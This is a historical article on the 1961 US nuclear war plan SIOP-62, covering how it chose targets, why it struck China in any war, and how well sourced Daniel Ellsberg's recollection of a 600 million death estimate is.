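# SIOP-62, the 1961 US Nuclear War Plan: Its Estimate of 600 Million Deaths and Its Use in Arguments about AI

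## How the plan worked and why it struck China in any war

From 1961 to 2003 the US military kept a plan for general nuclear war called the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first version, SIOP-62, was named for fiscal year 1962. It combined the bombers, missiles and carrier aircraft of the US services in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies, which American planners treated as a single enemy and called the Sino-Soviet bloc. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who advised the Pentagon on nuclear planning and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, expected the attack to kill about 600 million people. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have since used the plan as an example of what capable organisations can prepare to do without apparent alarm.

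The US government had not declassified any SIOP when William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects government documents, published an official history of the first one. Burr (2007) explains in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that even historical details have been hard to obtain. The best description from the planners' side is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy on 13 September 1961. The surviving text is missing its charts and some figures.

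### Before the merger

In the late 1950s the United States had several nuclear war plans. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command with most of the long-range weapons, had one, and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had their own. The plans overlapped more as bombs became smaller, because a fighter-bomber could now carry a weapon with the force of a million tons of TNT. A March 1960 analysis found that SAC planned to strike about half of the scheduled targets and the other commanders the rest, and that more than one commander often had an interest in the same target. Without close coordination, one aircraft could fly into the explosion of another's bomb. The Joint Chiefs had tried to coordinate the plans through conferences and through centres in England and Hawaii, but these did not keep up with the growing forces. The Navy's new Polaris missile submarines then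 raised the question of who should choose their targets. In August 1959 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Nathan Twining, asked his colleagues eighteen questions, including whether the country needed an integrated plan and who should write it.

In an interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg said President Eisenhower believed that matching the Soviet army on the ground would bankrupt the country, and that a limited nuclear war would not stay limited. So the United States relied on the threat of all-out nuclear war to deter even a conventional attack, such as a Soviet seizure of West Berlin. According to Ellsberg's *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), the Joint Chiefs thought general war would most probably begin with an American first strike as conventional fighting escalated. They thought preemption, a strike made in the belief that a Soviet attack was imminent,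 was less likely, and retaliation after a Soviet surprise attack least likely, but the target list was the same in all three cases.

In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs issued a common targeting policy and put General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, in charge of the planning, which he directed with a joint staff in Omaha. Most of the staff were SAC officers and, as Burr describes, they applied the methods they already knew. The Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense approved the plan on 2 December 1960. The Joint Chiefs' account says it took effect on 15 April 1961, while other accounts give 1 July, the first day of fiscal year 1962.

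### From 80,000 candidates to a timetable

The plan's choice of targets came from the earlier Study 2009, by the staff of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret government body that assessed the likely course of a nuclear war. Under Lieutenant General Hickey, the staff compared three sets of targets for possible American retaliation in 1963: mainly military sites, mainly cities and industry, and a combination called the optimum mix. They found shortcomings in the two narrower sets and no major limitation in the combined one. They concluded that a successful attack on the optimum mix should result in the United States "prevailing in general war". Eisenhower approved the concept on 12 February 1960.

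The staff had worked out how best to retaliate, assuming a surprise attack. The resulting target list then also applied to preemption and to a war that began with a tank attack in Germany.

Power's planners started from the Bombing Encyclopedia, a catalogue of more than 80,000 potential targets, and cut it to 3,729 installations that they judged essential. They grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and chose aim points, or desired ground zeros, from which one weapon could destroy several installations. This left 1,060 aim points, about 800 of them military. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, described more of the procedure in his September 1961 memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*. He wrote that the planners divided about five million points of value among the targets, placed the aim points to destroy as many targets as possible in each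 cluster, and assigned the most important targets to the forces most likely to survive and reach them.

The planners then added weapons to each aim point until they reached the "assurance" Eisenhower had asked for, which was at least 75 percent. In the Joint Chiefs' briefing, assurance means the probability of bringing a weapon to the bomb release line, where an aircraft drops its bomb. (Kaysen describes the requirement differently, as a 75 percent assurance of inflicting a set level of damage.) By Kaysen's averages, a single weapon had a 56.8 percent chance of delivery, so one was not enough. If weapons failed independently of one another, two would give 1 − 0.432², or about 81 percent, and three about 92 percent. Aircraft that could not operate in bad weather had only a 35.5 percent chance each, so a target left to them alone would have needed four. The planners also mixed weapons and bases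 to avoid depending on one kind of weapon or one set of bases. For example, they assigned a Jupiter, an Atlas and a Titan missile and three B-52 bombers to one target, whose name the censors removed.

The average assurance was 85 percent according to the official history and 87 percent according to Kaysen's memorandum, well above the minimum. These figures were less reliable than they look because the planners did not account for American bases that a Soviet attack might destroy before the bombers left, an essential consideration in a war of retaliation.

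The planners set the timing last. Missiles would arrive first, then aircraft from forward bases, then bombers from the United States. The earliest weapons would hit air defences on the periphery, opening corridors for later aircraft to fly deeper, a method the Joint Chiefs summarised as "bomb as you go". Each bomber or missile had a strike timing sheet that set out its part, and Burr suggests that the SIOP was essentially a stack of these sheets.

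The plan had 14 "options", each based on a different length of preparation time. Option 1 sent the alert force, which was ready for immediate launch and had 1,004 delivery systems (aircraft and missiles) with 1,685 weapons. One more hour would add 95 systems, and after six hours, under Option 7, there would be 1,658. Option 14 required at least 14 hours and sent everything, 2,244 systems with 3,267 weapons. The larger force would hit the alert force's targets again, to raise the odds of destroying them, and then attack more targets further down the list. No option had a different purpose, such as destroying Soviet bombers while sparing Soviet cities. The planners set aside no reserve because the Joint Chiefs' policy covered only the initial attack.

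The main sources disagree on the numbers, probably because the planners revised the plan as weapons entered and left service.

| | Joint Chiefs of Staff, 13 September 1961 | Kaysen, 5 September 1961 | Official history, in Burr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim points | 1,060 | 1,077 | 1,043 |
| Options | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Preparation for the full force | at least 14 hours | over 28 hours | 28 hours |
| Alert force | 1,004 systems, 1,685 weapons | 874 systems, 1,447 weapons | not given |
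| Full force | 2,244 systems, 3,267 weapons | 2,258 systems, 3,423 weapons | not given |
| In effect from | 15 April 1961 | 1 April 1961 | not given |

### Why China was a target

None of these steps required anyone to ask whether China was in the war. Under the Joint Chiefs' policy, the objectives were to destroy the nuclear forces and main military and government controls of the Sino-Soviet bloc as a whole, and to attack its major urban-industrial centres. Of the 1,043 aim points in the official history, 706 were in the Soviet Union. The other 337 were in China, Eastern Europe and other Communist countries, and the government still withholds the breakdown. But Kaysen's tables list 78 urban-industrial complexes in China, of which the planners had assigned 49 to the alert force. So even the smallest version of the attack, launched within minutes of a warning about Soviet missiles, would have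 struck dozens of Chinese cities.

Some officers saw the oddity at once. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan had a single list of countries and did not distinguish those at war with the United States from those that were not, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004).

The single list had a military justification. In a passage that Kaysen quotes, the Joint Chiefs warned that moving too many weapons from other targets to military ones could leave the Soviet and Chinese economies able to keep supporting the war. This reasoning treats China as part of the enemy's war economy and assumes that it would support a Soviet war, which was in doubt. According to Ellsberg, the two countries had split a couple of years before 1961, and American intelligence was slow to recognise it.

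Ellsberg, who visited the Pacific commands in 1959 and 1960 to study how they controlled their nuclear weapons, adds reasons unrelated to strategy. In his book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls that the planners there worked around the clock each year to produce one plan against the whole bloc, and did not have the capacity to write a second for war with the Soviet Union alone. Much of the work went into timing explosions to the second so that American bombs would not destroy American aircraft. Ellsberg also thought the admirals disliked the idea of a war without China because their forces would have had little to do beyond destroying Vladivostok and a few lesser targets in the Soviet Far East.

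This is one man's recollection, published more than half a century later, and it describes the Pacific Command's own planning, much of it before Omaha took over. It explains why planners had become used to making a single plan better than it explains why the Omaha staff kept to one. The official histories support the general point that plans took a lot of work to make. SIOP-62 took a few months, and its successor, SIOP-63, which offered five different attacks, took eight. A separate plan for the Soviet Union would therefore have been slow to produce, but the US government could have done it if someone senior had insisted.

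Power seems to have thought so. *The Doomsday Machine* reproduces Defense Department official John Rubel's recollection of an early briefing on the plan, at which someone asked whether it could change if China was not in the war. In Rubel's account, Power replied that it could, but that he hoped nobody would think of it, because "it would really screw up the plan". The Real News Network also quotes this passage.

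### How rigid was it?

Popular accounts often make a stronger claim. The blog post *Wednesday, September 13, 1961* (2011) quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan, who wrote in *The Atlantic* in October 2001 that SAC's logistics and training made a smaller attack impossible "even if the President wanted to".

The Joint Chiefs, however, told Kennedy that the planners had designed one feature for this purpose, called a withhold, which was an order to leave targets out. It could cover any or all of the satellites (the Soviet Union's dependent allies), but it could include their defences only with enough notice. The Joint Chiefs added that the president could in principle exempt any category of target in any area, because commanders kept positive control of their forces, meaning that bombers would not go on to attack without a further order. Their example was an order to make no direct attacks on cities.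 Kaysen also cites Power as saying that SAC could withhold, on a "calculated risk basis", the 11 weapons that its alert bombers carried for one location, whose name is deleted from the released text.

The planners could not rework the attack quickly. The Joint Chiefs said that no effective mechanism existed for doing so once the order had gone out. A president could exempt targets from SIOP-62, but he could not redirect the weapons assigned to them.

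The Joint Chiefs advised against even removing strikes from the plan, which they said carried "certain grave risks". Later bombers depended on earlier ones to destroy the defences along their routes. Most of the weapons were vulnerable, so any held back might not survive for later use. Because of fallout and the number of bases close to cities, the Soviets would probably be unable to tell a purely military attack from a total one, and many millions would die either way. The Joint Chiefs also thought that some Soviet weapons would reach the United States whatever the country did, and that hitting military targets harder would not change this much. They expected a Soviet attack to damage communications so badly that only a simple response would work.

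These are serious arguments about how to fight the Soviet Union, but they are much weaker as arguments for bombing China. Fallout might well hide the difference between an attack on Soviet bases and an attack on Soviet cities, but Soviet and Chinese leaders could easily have told whether China's cities had been destroyed. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964 and could not have struck back at the United States. Mutual support mattered only where the route to a Soviet target crossed Chinese defences, and the released text does not show how often it did. The argument about vulnerable forces still applies to China, since a Soviet strike could have destroyed bombers waiting on Pacific airfields, and so does the argument about simplicity. But the Joint Chiefs did not discuss in the briefing whether either one justifies destroying a country that has stayed out of the war.

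Kaysen had criticized the whole approach a week earlier, in his 5 September memorandum to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative. The Berlin crisis was at its height, and Kaysen doubted that SIOP-62 was of any use in it. He asked whether the president would really be ready to order the plan as the next step if the Soviets threw back an attack by three American divisions on the border between East and West Germany. Kaysen called the plan "an extremely blunt instrument" and argued that an attack on such a scale would give the Soviets warning and make their retaliation inevitable.

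Kaysen also saw a danger in false alarms. If SAC launched its bombers and then recalled them, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. The remaining bombers might be of little use in the meantime, because the planners had chosen targets for them on the assumption that an earlier wave had already struck. He feared that commanders who knew this would be tempted not to admit that an alarm was false.

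Part of his explanation for the plan's rigidity is close to what the Joint Chiefs would say themselves. Planners feared that a surprise attack would leave few weapons and no working chain of command, so a single plan known to everyone seemed safest. His less flattering reasons are that the planners saw no need to be selective, because they assumed the Soviets would hit American cities in any case, and that nobody seriously considered that American targeting might influence Soviet targeting. They also thought of winning as coming out ahead of the Soviets, even if both sides lost a large share of their people.

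Kaysen's alternative was also a first strike, but a small one, against the bombers and missiles that could reach the United States. His sketch had 88 aim points. The first wave would hit 62 of them, the bombers' home bases and the missile sites. About a third of the 62 were close enough to another for one aircraft to hit both, so the wave needed 41 bombers. He raised that to 55 to allow for losing a quarter on the way. He admitted that much of this was guesswork, including the assumption that the bombers could fly in low without being detected, and he asked for proper studies before anyone relied on it. The sketch shows that an alternative was conceivable in 1961, but not that one would have worked.

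Kaysen's proposal on China was brief and quite radical. His memorandum came with a draft order for new plans, for Taylor or the president to send. It directed that the attack fall solely on the Soviet Union unless the planners could give "adequate justification" for targets in other countries, so anyone who wanted China bombed would have had to make the case for it. Under SIOP-62, a president who wanted to spare China had to ask for an exception, and the Joint Chiefs listed no ready-made withhold for China as they did for the satellites. He could presumably have spared China by ordering commanders to hold back every category of target there, if he thought of it in time, the order got through, and he was willing to overrule the warning about grave risks.

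On 19 September, six days after the briefing, Taylor sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, a list of questions. The National Security Archive believes they reflected the concerns of Kennedy and his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara. One question in the *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer* was whether planners could eliminate whole areas from the attack, and at what risk. Censors have removed the words that follow "whole areas".

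## The estimate of 600 million deaths: what it counted and how well it is documented

The White House had sent the Joint Chiefs questions about nuclear war before Taylor's list. In the spring of 1961 Ellsberg, who was working for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, drafted a short set asking how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the United States carried out its plans for general war. He had intended it to come from McNamara, but Robert Komer, a deputy national security assistant to Kennedy, sent it in the president's name.

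### A graph and a table

Ellsberg did not think the Joint Chiefs had an answer. Air Force planners he worked with were convinced that nobody had ever calculated how many people the plans would kill in total. He left out the rest of the world so that the staff could not ask for more time to count the dead in Albania. He expected them either to admit that they had no estimate or to improvise one so low that he could easily discredit it. Either response would have helped McNamara in the bureaucratic fight to change the plan.

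The planners were wrong about this, because the Net Evaluation Subcommittee had been estimating deaths in a nuclear war for years, as the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes. Even Study 2009, the source of SIOP-62's choice of targets, forecast casualties of more than 35 percent of the population in the Soviet Union and 15 percent in China. But few people knew of this work, and historians did not learn of the subcommittee until the 1980s and 1990s.

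The Joint Chiefs answered within about a week with a graph of deaths over time. A straight line rose from 275 million, the number expected to die within hours, to 325 million at six months, an arbitrary cut-off. Injuries and fallout would cause the later deaths. The straight line is odd, since most people who die of acute radiation sickness do so within about two months. Perhaps the staff calculated only the two end points and joined them.

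That same morning Ellsberg drafted another question, asking for the deaths that American attacks would cause in every country, including deaths from fallout. About a week later Komer showed him the reply, a table with footnotes. As Ellsberg recalls it, the table added roughly:

- 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe;
- up to 100 million in Western Europe from fallout, depending on the wind, which varied mostly with the season;
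- at least 100 million, also from fallout, in mostly neutral countries near the bloc, such as Finland, Austria, Afghanistan, India and Japan.

Finland would be wiped out, he writes, by fallout from bombs exploding at ground level on the submarine pens in Leningrad.

With the six-month figure from the graph, the total is 325 + 100 + 100 + 100, or 625 million deaths. If the wind kept all fallout away from Western Europe, the total would be 525 million. Ellsberg rounds the total to 600 million, about a fifth of the three billion people then alive. He attributes it to the Joint Chiefs, but his 2009 account does not make clear whether their table included the total or he added up the parts himself.

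The figure of 600 million counts only deaths. Ellsberg had not asked about the injured, and the staff did not estimate their number. The figure also excludes deaths after the first six months and deaths from Soviet weapons, though Soviet retaliation could have killed many more people. Kaysen wrote in September 1961 that official calculations usually left out damage to the United States and its allies, although planners expected at least 16 million American casualties. In July, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee had briefed Kennedy on a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in 1963 that would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans outright.

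### Other estimates of the time

The subcommittee's reports also estimate deaths on the other side. In the 1958 report, the United States retaliates against every city in the bloc with more than 25,000 people. The attack kills 71 million people at once and 196 million within 30 days, out of 952 million. In the report that Kennedy heard about in July 1961, 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China are dead after a month. Both scenarios begin with a Soviet surprise attack, so the United States strikes back with whatever has survived. Ellsberg's question, by contrast, assumed that the plan would go ahead as written, which he told The Real News Network meant without much Soviet interference.

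The closest comparison is *Berlin Contingency Planning*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in June 1961, only weeks after the replies to Ellsberg. It answers questions from Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, who was reviewing policy on Berlin, and is based on SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs expected the full force to cause casualties among 54 percent of the Soviet population and 16 percent of the Chinese population. In a 2011 post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, Burr converted these percentages into 108 million Soviet and 104 million Chinese deaths, or 212 million in all.

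This conversion has two problems. First, Burr uses a Soviet population of 217 million, and 54 percent of that is 117 million, not 108 million, so the total should be about 221 million. Second, the Joint Chiefs wrote "casualties", which in military use normally includes the wounded, but Burr reads it as deaths. Kaysen, who worked with the same figures at the time, also read it as deaths, which is some reason to think Burr is right.

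The historian David Alan Rosenberg said at a colloquium, published in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), that full execution of the first SIOP was expected to kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China, which falls between the two ends of Ellsberg's graph. Some accounts add 40 million injured. The total is 325 million, the figure at the top of the graph, though this may be a coincidence. If Rosenberg and Ellsberg were describing the same calculation, one of them may have confused later deaths with injuries.

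| Estimate | Deaths | Who is counted, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Net Evaluation report, 1958 | 196 million | Sino-Soviet bloc, 30 days after US retaliation |
| Joint Chiefs' graph, spring 1961, according to Ellsberg | 275 to 325 million | Soviet Union and China, from the first hours to six months |
| Joint Chiefs' graph and table together, according to Ellsberg | about 600 million | The same, plus the rest of Europe and countries near the bloc, at six months |
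| Joint Chiefs' Berlin report, June 1961, as converted by Burr | 212 million | Soviet Union and China, fallout for 72 hours only |
| Net Evaluation report, July 1961 | 143 million | Soviet Union and China, one month after US retaliation |
| Rosenberg, in the Naval Historical Center colloquium | 285 million | Soviet Union and China, full execution of the plan |

*335 Million Dead* (2019) gives a higher figure of 335 million deaths within 72 hours in the Soviet Union, China and the satellites. But the article draws on the June 1961 report, and the parts it lists (108 million people in the Soviet Union, 16 percent of the Chinese and 4 million Eastern Europeans) add up to only about 216 million, so the higher figure is too unreliable to use.

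For the Soviet Union and China, the remaining estimates are fairly easy to reconcile. The June report counts fallout only for the first 72 hours and assumes that shelter blocks 60 percent of it. Kaysen thought its casualty figures were probably too low because the count stopped so soon. Deaths would have to rise by about half after the third day to get from 221 million to the 325 million on Ellsberg's graph. This is plausible, because in the 1958 report deaths nearly tripled between the initial attack and the thirtieth day.

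Ellsberg's 2009 claim that 275 million people would die within hours is harder to believe, because the Joint Chiefs' June report implies about 221 million casualties after three days. He may have misremembered the time scale. In the interview with The Real News Network, he said the 275 million would die within weeks, which fits the June report better.

Estimates like these also depend heavily on the assumed weapons. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data applied several sizes of bomb to an American target list from 1956. It estimated about 70 million deaths from one-megaton bombs exploding on the ground and 304 million from ten-megaton bombs exploding in the air. A gap of 50 or 100 million between two official estimates is therefore no reason to reject either.

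### The missing document

The other 300 million deaths are much less certain. The only evidence for them is Ellsberg's recollection of a table that he saw in 1961 and described in print decades later. *Cold War estimates of deaths in nuclear conflict* (Burr, 2023), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls the documentary record "elusive" and notes that the National Archives had not yet processed significant Pentagon records from the early 1960s, so the table might still be found.

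Burr's article first gave the Joint Chiefs' estimate as 275 million. The *Bulletin* later corrected this to roughly 600 million, explaining that the lower number did not include all the deaths in China, the Soviet Union and the satellites. The copy on the National Security Archive's website has the original figure. The correction brought the article into line with Ellsberg's book, *The Doomsday Machine*, but added no new evidence. Its explanation is also incomplete, because up to 200 million of the deaths in Ellsberg's total are outside those countries. The Federation of American Scientists also published the 600 million figure, but in a review of the same book, so Ellsberg is still the only witness to it.

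Ellsberg's accounts also differ about the contents of the single sheet of paper he held. He told the news programme Democracy Now! that it had the figure of 600 million on it. In 2009 he wrote that it was the graph, which stopped at 325 million, but later in the same article he described it as summarising the deaths of more than half a billion people. He seems to have merged the graph and the table in his memory. This is an ordinary mistake after half a century, and it does not suggest that he invented either document. Much of what he says about the plan, such as its single target list and lack of a reserve, agrees with declassified records, but some of those records were public before he wrote, which makes the agreement weaker support.

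Ellsberg's recollection of an estimated 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe can also be checked against the region's population. In the June report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the full force to cause 4,004,000 casualties in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania, or 4 percent of the population, which implies about 100 million inhabitants. Poland was the worst affected, with 2,636,000 expected casualties, or about 9 percent of its population. For 100 million people to die, the attack would have had to kill everyone in all six countries. Adding Yugoslavia and Albania brings the population to about 120 million, but the death rate would still be over 80 percent, far above the 54 percent casualties expected in the Soviet Union, the main target.

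The same organisation therefore seems to have produced two estimates for Eastern Europe, within weeks of each other, that differ by a factor of 25. Several explanations are possible, but no document confirms any of them.

One possible reason for the gap is that fallout would kill more people over six months than over three days, especially if they had no shelter. But this would hardly account for the whole gap, since the plan called for strikes only on military sites in these countries, mainly 166 airfields.

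A more promising explanation is that the two estimates covered different weapons. According to a note in Kaysen's memorandum, the June figures for casualties in the satellite countries included only those caused by forces committed to the SIOP. Commanders in Europe had other nuclear weapons for use against advancing armies. Rosenberg reports that by 1958 planners had allocated more than 3,500 weapons to NATO's supreme commanders, more than the 3,423 Kaysen counted in the SIOP's full force, although the two groups may have overlapped. Ellsberg's question about worldwide deaths covered all American attacks, so if the staff took it literally, they may have included deaths from a nuclear land war across Germany and Poland.

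Ellsberg may also have misremembered what the table showed. It could, for example, have given the number of people exposed to dangerous fallout, or a range whose upper end he remembered. He recalls about 100 million deaths in each of three regions, which suggests that the figures were very rough, either in the table or in his memory.

In January 1962 Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs what the plan would do to Poland, and General Lemnitzer sent him a reply that could help to settle the matter. The reply was still classified when Burr described the exchange in 2011, but Burr expected it to contain a number close to the one in the June report.

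The figure for neighbouring countries is also high. Finland, Austria and Afghanistan had only about 20 million people combined, so most of the 100 million deaths would have had to be in India, Japan or countries that Ellsberg does not name. If India and Japan accounted for all the rest, fallout alone would have killed about 15 percent of their people. That is close to the casualty rate the Joint Chiefs expected in China, where 78 cities were targets. In 1959 David Beckler, the executive director of Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, judged that fallout would cause "enormous" numbers of casualties but only a small portion of the total. Burr, who quotes him, notes that Beckler counted local fallout among the other causes, so he probably meant fallout far from the explosions. If so, his judgement is hard to reconcile with a table in which fallout outside the bloc causes up to a third of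 all deaths.

Replacing Ellsberg's figure for Eastern Europe with the 4 million in the June report would still leave a total of about 529 million deaths, or about 429 million if the wind also carried the fallout away from Western Europe. It is reasonable to believe that the Joint Chiefs expected around 300 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China and told the White House of very large numbers elsewhere. But "600 million" should be given as Ellsberg's report of their estimate until someone finds the table.

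### Famine

None of these estimates includes the effect of nuclear war on the climate, which scientists had not yet recognised. Ellsberg recalls in *Omnicide* that as late as 1982 the physicist Edward Teller assured him that thermonuclear weapons could not kill more than a quarter of the earth's population. According to the first papers on nuclear winter, published a year later, firestorms in cities would send smoke into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The smoke could stay there for a decade or more, blocking sunlight and cooling the surface until harvests failed. Most victims would then starve, many of them in countries that no bomb had hit.

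Ellsberg concludes that the American plans of the early 1960s would have starved nearly all of the three billion people then living. More recent research supports a very high toll, though not necessarily one that high. Burr cites a 2022 study that projected that a large nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, a little over 60 percent of today's population, mostly through famine. The same share of the 1961 population would be just under 2 billion people, about three times Ellsberg's 600 million.

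This is only a rough illustration, because the weapons, the cities and the food supply were all different in 1961. The modern projection is also uncertain, because it depends on how much of each city would burn, how much of the soot would reach the stratosphere and how long it would stay there. The number of deaths also depends on what the survivors do, for example whether countries with surplus food keep exporting it, and whether farmers can switch to hardier crops or give people the grain they now feed to animals.

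## What officials saw, and what the planning left out

Ellsberg was surprised that neither his question nor their own answer embarrassed the Joint Chiefs. He found this hard to reconcile with the planners he knew. He consulted the colonels by day and drank beer with them in the evenings, and he thought them capable, conscientious and no worse than the people doing the same work in Russia. He concluded that people who could report such a number so calmly would also carry out the plan if ordered to.

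A more ordinary explanation for the calm is that the Net Evaluation Subcommittee had been giving presidents similar numbers for years. Its 1958 report estimated 196 million dead in the Sino-Soviet bloc, and according to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower thought that level of destruction was about right. But he also said that there was a "human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and that it would be wrong to demand the complete pulverisation of the Soviet Union. He therefore asked for Study 2009, which led to SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs had little reason to think that a new president would dismiss them over numbers his predecessor had accepted.

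Some senior officials knew roughly how many people the plan would kill. It is harder to explain why that estimate had so little influence on the plan.

### What counted as success

The planners judged SIOP-62 target by target. Their rules required a minimum assurance of success against each important target but set no limit on enemy deaths. Burr quotes an instruction to keep civil destruction, in some circumstances, to the "minimum demanded by military necessity", but what counted as necessary depended largely on the damage requirements.

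The services bargained over how likely the plan had to be to destroy each target. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *The Bomb* (2021) that SAC wanted a 97 percent chance of destroying each of the 200 most important targets and a 93 percent chance for another 400. The Navy negotiated these figures down. The final plan required 97 percent for seven targets, 95 percent for 213, 90 percent for 592 and 80 percent for 715.

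Small changes in these percentages greatly changed the number of weapons needed. If weapons fail independently at Kaysen's average rate, and any that arrive destroy their targets, each target needs two weapons for 80 percent assurance, three for 90 percent, four for 95 percent and five for 97 percent. The extra weapons would usually arrive too and kill more people, but the planners counted only the added assurance.

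George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, went to Omaha with the weapons scientist George Rathjens to look at the plan. Rathjens had asked the CIA which Soviet city most resembled Hiroshima, and he asked a SAC officer what the plan assigned to it. According to Kaplan, the plan assigned it one 4.5-megaton bomb, plus three 1.1-megaton bombs in case the first was a dud. Together they had more than 600 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

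To limit harm to some civilians, the Joint Chiefs set maximum radiation doses for friendly, neutral and satellite areas around the Soviet Union and China. The planners tried to stay within these limits by planning to explode many weapons in the air instead of on the ground, because airbursts produce less local fallout. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) says that SIOP-62 stayed within the limits, but Burr reports that the history of SIOP-62 itself says the strikes would have exceeded them.

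The method of calculation may explain part of the disagreement. The planners assumed that one weapon would explode at each aim point, although the full force had 3,423 weapons for 1,043 aim points, more than three for each. They also left out Soviet explosions and any American weapons outside the SIOP. A plan could therefore meet the radiation limit in their calculations while exposing Finns or Japanese to far more than the limit allowed. No such limit applied to people in the Soviet Union and China. Air Force officers called the destruction of nearby factories and people a "bonus" from bombing a military site.

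### Who saw the whole plan

Few of the people who worked on the plan needed to know its estimated death toll. One officer might choose aim points and another might route bombers around air defences, and neither needed the figure to do his job. Secrecy also limited what people knew. Even the regular members of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, who included the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, did not know about the study that led to SIOP-62.

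This arrangement lasted a long time. In *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, a 1999 speech, General George Lee Butler recalls taking command of SAC in January 1991 and seeing the full war plan for the first time in 30 years of service. It listed 12,500 targets. He told his staff, who were aghast, that he would examine every one. He reasoned that he would have learned everything about a target if there were only one, and that he should not feel less responsible because there were many. He doubted that anyone had done this before, since each section of the plan belonged to a different group. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he writes that the review took three years but that three months were enough to convince him that the plan was grotesque.

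Butler was describing a much later plan and could only guess what his predecessors had read. Still, his account fits the Air Force planners' belief in 1961 that no total existed.

War games were another way to learn what the plan would do, and Power stopped some of them. In August 1961 the Navy sent his staff the results of its own simulation of SIOP-62. Power objected that civilian contractors had taken part and might have compromised the plan. He stopped his staff's hand-played games, had the information from them destroyed, and asked the Joint Chiefs to halt other commands' games involving SAC forces. The Navy was confident that nothing had leaked. The Joint Chiefs banned contractors but let commanders keep testing the parts of plans that concerned them. Power's worry about secrecy may have been sincere, though he also thought the Navy's conclusions were wrong.

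The division of work explains the colonels' ignorance, but not why their superiors approved the plan after seeing charts of the deaths.

### Fire

When Power presented the plan in December 1960, Rear Admiral John Hyland complained that it measured damage by blast alone and ignored heat, fire, smoke and fallout. (Estimates of deaths did include fallout.) According to Kaplan, SAC's staff replied that studies of Second World War bombing had given them plenty of data on blast but almost none on the other effects, which also varied with the weather.

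Lynn Eden, in *Whole World on Fire*, traces the omission further back. The Air Force believed in precision bombing, so it learned to predict blast damage very well, but it did not build up comparable knowledge of fire. Experts outside the military had the same bias. Her book describes nuclear tests of the early 1950s that were partly meant to help predict damage. Cunningham (2005) repeats a remark by the physicist Theodore Postol, who was amazed that the structures had burned down while the researchers worried about a nail. On Eden's account, the Air Force kept doing the calculation it was good at, and nobody had to decide to hide anything.

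The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) disputes some of the book's physics in a critical review, *Whole World on Fire*. He points out that a bomb exploding at the right height does far more blast damage than one on the ground, and that Eden's main comparison uses ground explosions. He says that blast destroyed a much larger area of Hiroshima than fire did, and that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires until the 1980s. He also accuses Eden of alleging a conspiracy where he sees only inertia, which seems unfair, since her own explanation is mostly inertia.

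Zimmerman concedes that weapons well above 100 kilotons are useful primarily for starting fires, and that the physicist Hans Bethe had said so by 1950. The average weapon in SIOP-62's full force was far larger than that, with a yield of about 2.3 megatons by Kaplan's figures. The planners may have had no good way to calculate the effects of the fires, but they were certainly wrong to treat them as zero.

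Ellsberg argues that counting deaths from fire would have raised the toll to a billion or more, because fire from most strategic weapons reaches two to five times as far as blast. Milan's *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates* quotes a passage from *The Doomsday Machine* in which Ellsberg doubles the deaths on the Joint Chiefs' graph, to 650 million in the Soviet Union and China. Adding the 300 million deaths he recalls for other countries brings the total to 950 million.

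Ellsberg is right that leaving out fire made the estimate too low, but his doubling of it is a guess, and the result is probably too high. It would require three quarters of the roughly 870 million people in the Soviet Union and China to die within six months. Most Chinese lived in the countryside, where city fires would not reach them, and many people inside the burning areas would already have been counted as blast or fallout deaths.

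The omission also made the attack larger. A planner who ignores fire underestimates the damage each bomb does, and so asks for more bombs. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific made this argument in 1961. They wanted the planners to count fire and radiation so that the attack would need fewer weapons. SAC knew it was leaving out these effects once Hyland complained, if not before.

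### The briefings

Kaplan counts 32 officers and officials at the briefing on the finished plan in Omaha on 1 December 1960. One chart showed tens of millions of Chinese deaths. Kaplan identifies General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, as the person who asked Power about sparing China. When Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, asked the Joint Chiefs for comments the next day, Shoup said that a plan that killed millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war" was not a good plan, and not the American way. Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved the plan without changes.

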